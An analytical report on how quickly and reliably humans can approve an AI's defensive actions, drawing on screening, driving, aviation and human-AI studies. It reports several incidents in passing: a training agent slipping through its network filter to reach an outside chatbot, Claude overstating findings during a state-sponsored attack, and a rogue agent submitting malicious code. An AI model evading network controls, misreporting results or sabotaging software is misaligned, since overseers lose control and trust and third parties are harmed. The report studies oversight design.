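The readers probably missed the same cancers mainly because the mammograms didn't show them, rather than through carelessness. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in which only 20 to 25 per cent of the cancers that appeared between screenings were visible on the earlier mammogram. If that holds for the Dutch women, only about 125 of the 250 cancers could have been seen, and an independent second reader would have found roughly 100 of those. The actual number was 82, which isn't far below. A third radiologist looking at the same mammograms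 couldn't have found the invisible cancers either.

Some screening programmes ask the two readers to discuss their disagreements, which reduces false alarms. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with discussion raised the share of cancers found from 63.9 to 68.6 per cent, while referrals rose only from 1.24 to 1.36 per cent of women. But in one case, the readers discussed and dismissed a cancer that the first reader had flagged. Discussion also takes time, which an approval pool may not have.

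Letting the second person overrule the first can cancel much of the benefit of having two. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave radiologists mammograms that an AI or a colleague had already marked. The second reader's decision was final. In 52 readings the first reader had missed a cancer, and the second found it in 20 of them. But in 13 other readings the second reader dismissed a cancer that the first had found, so the net gain was only seven.

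Second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague, mainly by dismissing the AI's false alarms. They corrected an error in 19 per cent of cases when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI, and in 14 per cent when they didn't. An approval screen should therefore show whether an AI or a colleague wrote the recommendation.

### Groups advised by one AI

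*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing several approvers with one brief. The researchers asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Everyone saw predictions from COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts have used, and each group had to agree on an answer in a chat room.

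When COMPAS was wrong, individuals followed it 53 per cent of the time and groups 68 per cent. A majority of three individuals voting independently would have followed it about 54 per cent of the time, so the discussion itself seems to have drawn groups towards the AI. In the chat logs, some people used the prediction as a starting point and some groups used it to settle disagreements, which may explain this. Groups also followed the AI more often when it was right, and their overall accuracy (58 per cent) was about the same as that of individuals (55 per cent).

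A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave logic puzzles to 22 individuals and six groups of four, with a simulated AI that got 13 of 19 puzzles right. The groups were less likely than individuals to adopt the AI's wrong answers, and they solved 75 to 79 per cent of the puzzles, while individuals solved 69 per cent.

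The difference between the tasks may explain this. One person who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the AI is wrong, but nobody can prove that a defendant won't reoffend. Approval requests involve both kinds of question. An engineer can phone a supplier to confirm that it is doing maintenance, but the group can only estimate how much harm an hour without medication orders will do.

### Giving approvers different evidence

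Parallel approvers add safety to the extent that they have different reasons for being right or wrong. The hospital could have a separate AI write each approver's brief without seeing the others. If each brief then misled its reader on a different 5 per cent of bad requests, the majority's error rate would fall from 5.7 per cent to 2.7 per cent. But if the intruder has altered the server's logs, all the briefs based on those logs will be wrong at the same time. It would be safer to give one approver the brief and another the network provider's records, which the intruder can't reach from the server.

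Separate briefs will sometimes disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of three and five AI advisers and found that people relied less on the majority's advice when the panel was split, but their decisions weren't necessarily more accurate. An approver who gets two conflicting briefs still needs a way to check which is right, such as the original log entries or a phone number for the supplier.

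The hospital could also divide the questions among the approvers. One engineer could check whether the intrusion is real while the night nurse in charge checks whether the wards have printed their medication lists. Each person should have to approve their own part, rather than the group deciding by majority vote, because two engineers shouldn't be able to outvote a nurse who knows that the lists are missing. The wait is then as long as the slowest check.

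If the action is easy to undo, the hospital can get some of the speed of a first answer and some of the safety of a majority. The AI disconnects the server on the first yes while the other two approvers keep judging, and it reconnects the server if both say no. If response times are exponential with a 3-minute mean, as before, a mistaken disconnection that both colleagues catch would last about four and a half minutes on average. The nurses could probably manage without the server for that long. However, an approver may take less care when they know that two colleagues can reverse the decision.

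## How short human approval can get

The latency floor is the shortest approval latency possible while a human still understands and decides. It consists of the time a person takes to notice the request, read it, understand it and choose. The other delays can be short, because a computer can draft, sort and route a request in seconds, and enough idle overseers nearly eliminate the queue.

### What faster software can save

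In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on speeding up any job when one part of it stays as slow as before. If that part takes up a share $h$ of the original time, and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, Amdahl's law gives

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h+\dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

Suppose an approval takes ten minutes and one of them is human judgement, so $h$ is 0.1. If everything else becomes ten times faster, the other nine minutes shrink to 54 seconds and the whole approval takes just under two minutes, a 5.3-fold gain. If the nine minutes vanish altogether, the approval still takes one minute, so better software can make it at most ten times faster.

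In the 800-second hospital example, the engineer takes 540 seconds: six minutes to wake up and log in, one to read and two to judge. Making every other step instant would make the approval only 1.5 times faster. With an overseer already at a desk, the approval takes 440 seconds, including 180 for the overseer to read and judge, so speeding up the other steps could make it up to 2.4 times faster.

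Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, which isn't quite true of a person. A clear brief might cut a minute of judgement to half a minute, and a muddled one might double it. The law also assumes that the parts come one after another. The hospital's AI could instead phone the engineer as soon as it suspects an intruder, and finish its investigation while the engineer wakes up. If both take six minutes, the engineer is at the screen when the request arrives, and waking adds nothing to approval latency. But many suspicions won't lead to a request. If only one in five does, the engineer's phone rings five times as often as it would if the AI called only when it had a request.

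### How long each human step takes

Driving research has often measured how fast people respond to an alert. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the average as 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For real vehicles, Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

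This variation is partly because people take longer when they have more time. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared. In another, drivers with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds to take over. So a measured response time can be much longer than the time a person needs. But drivers with less time took over less safely.

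Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal. Drivers were also faster if they weren't holding a device and had already practised a take-over in the same experiment. These findings probably apply to overseers too. A request that appears silently in a browser tab is easy to miss, and overseers should practise using the approval screen before their first real emergency.

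Reading speed varies much less. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. A later experiment, *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, measured 252. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word brief takes 38 seconds. These rates are for ordinary prose, and most people probably read log entries and server names more slowly.

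The participants in the later experiment read aloud at only 160 words a minute. At that rate, the hospital's AI would take 56 seconds to read the brief over the phone. But the engineer can listen while walking to the laptop, so listening could still save time overall.

An overseer who was doing something else also has to work out what is going on. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. A driver can see most of the problem by looking up, but an engineer has to remember which systems depend on the medication server, so 10 seconds is probably too short for the engineer.

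Choosing among options takes very little time if the person already knows which response fits which signal. William Hick's experiments in the 1950s led to a formula for this kind of choice:

$$T = a + b\,\log_2(n+1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of equally likely options, $a$ is the time it takes to see the signal and move a finger, and $b$ is roughly 0.15 seconds. Going from two options to eight adds only about a quarter of a second. But Hick's participants only had to press the key that matched a lamp, not weigh a possible intruder against late insulin doses.

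No experiment gives a minimum time for that kind of judgement, but trials with security tasks give some idea. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who had the AI's verdict spent 51 seconds on each email, including reading. In the ContextBuddy trial, people who had the assistant spent 142 seconds on each security alert. Reading for 38 seconds and then judging for 45 would take 83 seconds, which is between the two.

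### Three estimates of the floor

The floor depends mostly on what the overseer is doing when the request arrives.

| Step | Already watching the case | On duty, doing other work | Asleep, on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 3 s | 3 s | Part of waking up |
| Waking up and logging in | None | None | 5 min |
| Regaining awareness | None | 7 s | 9 s |
| Reading | 8 s | 38 s | 48 s |
| Judging | 10 s | 45 s | 56 s |
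| Total | About 20 s | About 1.5 min | About 7 min |

The person already watching needs only to read a 30-word update and decide whether it changes their view of the situation. The ten seconds allowed for this is a guess. The five minutes allowed for waking up matches the response time Google typically expects of on-call engineers when a critical service fails. The later steps in the last column assume that sleep inertia slows the engineer to 80 per cent of normal speed, in line with the fire-alarm experiment.

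The time for judging is the least certain entry. The total is about one minute if the on-duty overseer needs 15 seconds to judge, and nearly three minutes if they need two minutes. Cutting the brief from 150 words to 75 saves only 19 seconds.

These are also averages, and some answers take much longer. In the two driving experiments with the stop sign and the countdown, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 30 and 50 per cent of the average. Suppose it is 40 per cent for overseers, and that their response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long tail typical of human responses. One on-duty answer in twenty would then take more than 2 minutes 40 seconds. A hospital that needs an answer within 90 seconds would get it too late nearly half the time.

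The 20-second estimate applies only when an overseer is already watching the case, which means something drew their attention to it earlier. It therefore applies to follow-up requests and rarely to the first sign of an intruder. Even if someone happened to be watching at that first sign, 20 seconds would use up most of the 27 seconds that CrowdStrike's fastest intruder needed to reach a second machine.

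### Drivers, pilots and missile-warning officers

Some people already make safety decisions faster than an on-duty overseer could, but other people have done much of the work in advance.

A driver taking over from automation can respond in 3 seconds because years of practice have made braking and steering nearly automatic. The driver has no brief to read, and the goal is usually clear: avoid a collision. The automated car may also start slowing down while it waits. When even this response has to be rushed, drivers tend to overreact, and Liang and colleagues call the result "rush control". The driving figures support the estimates for noticing an alert and regaining awareness, but they are of little use for estimating how long it takes to judge unfamiliar evidence.

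Airline pilots get a collision warning when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The system first announces the traffic, which gives the crew several seconds to prepare, and then tells them to climb or descend. Standard procedure gives pilots 5 seconds to respond, or 2.5 if the instruction changes. Engineers decided years earlier how the system would choose the manoeuvre, and airlines train pilots to follow it unless that would be unsafe. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself.

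This training matters because a pilot who stops to weigh the instruction may run out of time. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's order to descend despite their collision system's instruction to climb, while the other crew had followed their own system's instruction to descend. Pilots can respond in 5 seconds mainly because they have agreed beforehand to follow the instruction without reconsidering it, so their speed isn't a good guide to how fast a hospital engineer could make a decision.

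Officers who assess missile warnings have a job much closer to an overseer's. They must judge whether the evidence is real, and either a false alarm or a missed attack could be catastrophic. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote that the crew on duty had about three minutes to give a first assessment. Their preparation includes staffed posts, open phone lines, rehearsed procedures and more than one kind of sensor.

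In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to assess a satellite warning of five American missiles. He expected a real first strike to involve far more, knew that the satellite system was new, and had no confirmation from ground radar. He correctly reported a false alarm, which investigators later attributed to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's reasons came from outside the warning, so he needed time to compare it with what he already knew.

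Three minutes is about twice the on-duty estimate of a minute and a half, and it covers only an assessment, since other people would decide how to respond. This suggests the estimate is low for a hard case with conflicting evidence, though it may be about right for a routine one.

### Getting the answer carried out

Approval latency lasts until the human's answer takes effect, and computers can also be slow to carry it out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is one of the safeguards OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026.

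A cancelled research job can continue for up to 35 seconds, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The software that runs the model checks a job's permission each time the job requests more output, but it keeps recent permissions in a temporary store, which can be out of date. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests.

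A 35-second delay would add more than a third to the on-duty estimate and nearly triple the estimate for someone already watching. At the hospital, laying the technical groundwork for disconnecting the server may therefore help more than shortening the brief.

Stopping an agent took much longer in an incident two months earlier. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent in training found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

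The employee took 3 minutes to acknowledge the alert, which was only 2 per cent of the time from the alert to the stop. That was still 60 times the 3 seconds a driver needs to respond, although acknowledging an alert may include some reading. Real organisations can easily be much slower than the minimum, and they can often save more time by fixing the last stage than by hurrying the person.

OpenAI now also stops a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is enough time for even someone who was asleep to respond. The rule works because stopping a research job mainly costs money, whereas the hospital has no such harmless default.

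### Many short approvals

When a defender needs several approvals in a row, the minimum approval time applies to each one. Even if each approval takes only 45 seconds, twenty take 15 minutes, more than half of the average breakout time.

The total approval time for a 20-step task also depends on who answers. If one on-duty overseer takes a minute and a half to answer the first request and then stays with the case, the other 19 requests might take 20 seconds each, for a total of about 8 minutes. If a pool sends every request to whoever is free, each new person has to learn the case from the beginning, and the 20 approvals take half an hour. A pool should therefore send follow-up requests to the first overseer, unless that person is too busy.

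Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations with few human approvals. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People approved the move from scouting a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to move between machines, and the final choice of data to take.

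Rude Vulture's *AI Carries Out First Large-Scale State-Sponsored Cyberattack with Minimal Human Input* reports that humans made four to six critical decisions per campaign. A campaign here may mean an attack on a single target, since Anthropic writes that operators began campaigns by entering a target.

Anthropic also gives rough times for two of these approvals. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and test a way in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take. These reviews served a purpose, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

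If the longer reviews went with the longer stretches of work, human review took up only 3 to 5 per cent of the total time. By Amdahl's law, removing it would have made the attack at most about 5 per cent faster, assuming the reviewers answered promptly. The attackers therefore had little reason to give up human approval to save time.

Unlike the attackers' AI, which had hours of work to do between approvals, a defender's AI has almost nothing to do except wait. In the hospital example, it needs 5 seconds to prepare its request and 15 to disconnect the server, while even an on-duty overseer needs about 93. Human approval takes up more than 80 per cent of the total time, and removing it would make the response between five and six times faster.

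Defenders can copy part of the attackers' method by asking a person to approve a whole phase instead of each step. At its peak, the attackers' AI made several requests a second. Approving a thousand of those individually, at 45 seconds each, would have taken one person twelve and a half hours. But an attacker can pause between phases at a convenient point and wait until morning for approval, while a defender usually has to ask when the intruder moves.

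### Which decisions can wait for a person

Many of the decisions in defending a network leave much more time than the floor requires.

| Decision | Time the defender has | Can a person approve it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping software that spreads by itself | Seconds | No |
| Keeping an intruder from a second machine | 27 seconds at worst, 29 minutes on average | Sometimes |
| Installing a patch | Usually hours or days | Yes, for now |
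| Reporting a breach | Up to 72 hours for personal data under EU law | Yes |
| Rebuilding damaged systems | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Choosing a long-term strategy | Weeks or months | Yes |

Long before attackers had AI agents, software could spread faster than people could decide how to respond. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between servers, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. In the minute and a half an on-duty person might take to approve one action, that number could double more than 10 times, turning one infected machine into about 1,500. People can't approve actions one by one if the actions have to happen faster than the latency floor, the shortest time a human approval can take.

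Whether a human can approve an action in time to keep an intruder from reaching a second machine depends on how fast the AI detects the intruder and whether the human is already on duty. Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, known as the breakout time. At that speed, an on-duty overseer can answer in time if detection takes no more than about 27 minutes, and an engineer woken at home can if it takes no more than 22. If the intruder needs only 5 minutes, the engineer will be too late even if detection is instant, but the on-duty overseer may still answer in time. Paying someone to stay awake therefore makes timely human approval possible for many more intrusions.

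Patching may not remain one of the slower tasks. An article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the publication of a vulnerability and the first known attack on it. The average fell below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects an average of one hour by the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028. If that happens, an attack could begin somewhere before an on-duty overseer finishes reading the request to patch.

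But any particular hospital is rarely the first target, so most defenders will have longer than the average suggests. They may still have much less time than today, because an attacker with many AI agents can reach a large number of targets soon after the first. One approval can cover an urgent patch on hundreds of machines.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

One objection to worrying about how long human approval takes at minimum is that cyber conflict is fast only in its tactics. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) assesses 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that other scholars had collected, including that it moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. If the outcome depends mainly on the slower levels, waiting a few minutes for approval shouldn't matter much.

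The espionage campaign offers some support for this. Its AI, Claude, worked for hours between human decisions and kept track of operations across several days. A defender who noticed the scouting could have approved stronger passwords or closed off a server well before the attackers took any data. The PaperCut victims likewise had days to install the patch. In both cases, an early decision could have helped more than a quick one during the attack, even if it took longer to make.

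However, a fast tactical loss can remove options before the slower levels can consider them. If ransomware encrypts the hospital's medication records at 3:10, the managers who meet at nine can decide how to rebuild them, but it's too late to decide whether to protect them. The slower levels may also speed up. They are slow partly because people have to study targets, write tools and read stolen files, and the espionage campaign's AI did much of that work in hours.

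So the objection holds for patching, rebuilding and long-term planning, where a deferential AI loses little by waiting for approval. It is much weaker for containment, where a few minutes can determine whether the hospital loses one server or its whole network.

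## How often approvers catch a wrong recommendation, and what helps

Approval within 90 seconds protects the hospital only if the engineer would have rejected a bad request. Several experiments have measured how often people reject a machine's bad recommendations by giving them some that the researchers knew were wrong.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered Claude Code's permission prompts as they worked. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

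The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, the AI filter in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. They caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

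Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of all permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about that often, by the end they were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a safe one, and their approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe. But Anthropic didn't report how often testers rejected harmless prompts, or whether the dangerous prompt came at a random moment. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly the ones who clicked fastest, tiredness explains only part of the drop.

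There are good reasons to think that a hospital engineer would do better than 13.6 per cent. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. They reviewed dozens of commands without a brief to explain the purpose or the risks, while the engineer may get one request a night. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the experiment in the announcement that made the classifier the default. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A subtle mistake in a well-written brief could be harder to spot.

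People can do far better when judging safety is their only task. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of problems related to AI oversight. For one set, people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Without AI help, the most common answer among three raters was correct for 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans. Combining three answers helps, but probably not enough to explain the gap between this figure and 13.6 per cent. The lower figure is therefore better evidence of what people catch when approval requests keep interrupting other work than of what they are able to notice.

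### Automation bias, anchoring and lost vigilance

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

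| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group of radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. But every radiologist saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was also simulated, so the results may not carry over to a real product. Radiologists might soon stop trusting a system that was wrong three times in ten.

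Automation bias can also make people miss what the machine leaves out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported in July 2026 on a study in which ten professional mammogram readers looked at 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

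Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze paused slightly less often on the images with unmarked cancers, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The tool's false alarms didn't seem to mislead them in the same way. On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers gave the correct all-clear 39 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent without AI. The study was small, and everyone read without AI first, but it suggests that an omission in a brief may be more dangerous than a false claim. The engineer can question a brief that wrongly says no maintenance is under way, but has nothing to prompt a check of the pharmacy server if the brief never mentions it.

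Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65, although the number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant. The "85 per cent chance that there is an intruder" in the hospital's brief is relevant, so it could easily have a stronger effect. An engineer who would have said 60 per cent without seeing the brief might say 75 per cent after reading it.

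People who form their own opinion before seeing the AI's may still accept wrong advice almost as often, which suggests that seeing the answer first is not the whole problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists who saw manipulated AI advice first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent). When they judged first and could then revise, they changed to the wrong answer in 61 of 180 cases (34 per cent). The researchers call the second error anchoring too, but it looks more like deference, since the radiologists already had an answer of their own.

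Time pressure could make all of this worse, which matters for any attempt to shorten approval. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 pathology experiment, medical experts estimated whether more than a quarter of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. They gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. This rate was the same with and without time pressure, but under time pressure the estimates in those cases were further from the truth. With only 38 cases, this is weak evidence that hurrying an overseer makes mistakes larger but not more common.

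Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines over time, as it did in the people who watched Mackworth's dial. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

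Breast screening can't do much about this. Only about 0.4 per cent of the women have cancer, and Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that even if software settled half of the cases, the share among the rest would only double to 0.8 per cent. Filtering can make a much larger difference to approval requests. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the two-stage classifier raised the dangerous share of the overseer's requests from 1 per cent to about two thirds. Without a filter, improving the AI lowers that share. The overseer then gets less practice at rejecting bad requests and may miss a larger proportion of those that remain.

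### When AI advice helps more than it hurts

Experiments with planted mistakes leave out the benefit of correct advice, and advice is often right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. RSNA (2025), a society of radiologists, also reported a study in which AI support improved breast cancer detection.

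*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). The losses came mainly from tasks where people made a decision, such as approving a request, rather than tasks where they created something.

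*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, now covers 420 papers. Its October 2026 results are similar. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), so newer AI hasn't eliminated the problem.

Organisations may still have reason to keep both the AI and the person. They often can't tell in advance which is better at a particular kind of request. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, while a hospital cares much more about some mistakes than others.

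The results of Shi and colleagues show how much this matters. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from an AI with a short reason for each. Where the AI's own answer was right, this help raised accuracy by 7.3 points. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent to 20.6, or 16.1 points. If the AI is wrong in a share $p$ of cases, the help raises average accuracy when

$$7.3\,(1-p) > 16.1\,p$$

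The AI therefore has to be right in more than 69 per cent of cases. If approving a bad request does ten times as much harm as refusing a good one, the 16.1 becomes 161, and the AI has to be right in about 96 per cent of cases for its help to be worth having. Even that threshold may be too low, because people would probably rely more on an AI that was nearly always right and catch fewer of its mistakes.

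The same pattern appeared with the unsafe plans. People working alone recognised 89.7 per cent of them, compared with 81.2 per cent with the three suggested answers and 84.9 per cent when the AI split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them itself. Both methods made people better at recognising safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

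People sometimes stop an AI when it matters. In July 2026, a software maintainer refused malicious code from an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student had warned the maintainer beforehand.

### Changing what the overseer sees

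The simplest remedy is to give overseers the AI's evidence but not its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test of this. People checked whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI assistant did the same job by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict with a confidence score. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work. The table gives results for those 280 sentences.

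| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two full AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Selected quotations were the only form of help that improved decisions when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. They also didn't obviously take longer to use. People made one judgement every 243 seconds in a follow-up where everyone had quotations, compared with an average of one every 254 seconds across the ten original groups, most of which had some other form of help. The difference means little because the figures come from different experiments.

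In the hospital's longer brief, leaving out the recommendation and the 85 per cent figure would save about 4 seconds of reading, but the engineer might need longer than that to compare the options without them. The AI would still choose which log entries to show, and a poor choice could mislead the engineer as badly as a wrong recommendation.

Quotations also stopped helping on the hard sentences once people had practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, those working alone had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent over the whole set, and people now did worse with the full display of quotations, verdict and confidence than with no help. An approval screen designed for new overseers may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

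DeepMind got its best overall result by letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and combining the answers of several people, who were shown quotations, on the rest. This method was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. Using it for consequential actions would be filtering, though a deferential AI could still use its confidence to choose which requests need a longer brief or a second overseer. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of ways to choose between a human's answer and an AI's. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was better overall, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an AI's confidence will identify the requests it gets wrong.

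#### A second AI arguing the other side

In the DeepMind experiment, opposing arguments stopped people from relying too much on the AI, but they also removed the benefit of its correct answers. People may have ignored both arguments. People shown opposing arguments did significantly worse than those shown selected quotations.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. The hospital's AI has read logs that the engineer hasn't, so a debate might work better there. But if two AIs tend to make the same mistakes, they may both overlook the same objection. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for those of people and AI.

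A complete opposing brief of 150 words would take the engineer 38 seconds to read. The "strongest case against" in the hospital's longer brief has 43 words and takes 11 seconds. Nobody has measured how much such a short objection helps, but it seems worth including because it takes so little time to read.

#### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An overseer can also read the situation, the evidence and the options, choose one, and only then see what the AI recommends. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which requiring people to decide first reduced over-reliance. However, it hardly helped Pesapane's radiologists. The other studies in which people judged first found fewer harmful changes of mind. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw an AI's answer and could then switch. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of cases,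 and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 per cent.

These rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Pesapane and colleagues counted only cases with wrong advice, while the 7 per cent in the pathology experiment is a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right. In that experiment's 560 assessments, people corrected their own mistake 29 times and adopted the AI's mistake 38 times, so listening to the AI made them slightly less accurate on balance.

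The added time can be small if the screen treats the engineer's first choice as an answer. If the engineer chooses to disconnect the server and the AI recommends the same, the AI can go ahead at once, so only disagreements add time. If the engineer disagrees with the AI on one request in five, and then needs 4 seconds to read the recommendation and another 45 to think again, the average delay is about 10 seconds per request. These figures are estimates. The hospital could also require an engineer who changes sides to name the evidence that persuaded them, which would take a little longer but might prevent some of the deference seen among the radiologists.

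The hospital can also use first choices to see how often its engineers disagree with the AI, which it can't learn from a record of approvals alone.

#### Access to the raw data

An engineer who doubts a brief needs access to the original logs, but access alone may do little. In the DeepMind experiment, people who got search results without selected quotations did no better than people without help, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the Microsoft Research study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who had a checklist linked to the full log found errors faster and felt more confident, but showed no meaningful gain in accuracy.

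The AI needs access to the sources too. In the study by Shi and colleagues, help from an AI that couldn't search the web lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions. An AI that can't read the supplier's records shouldn't write confidently about what the supplier is doing.

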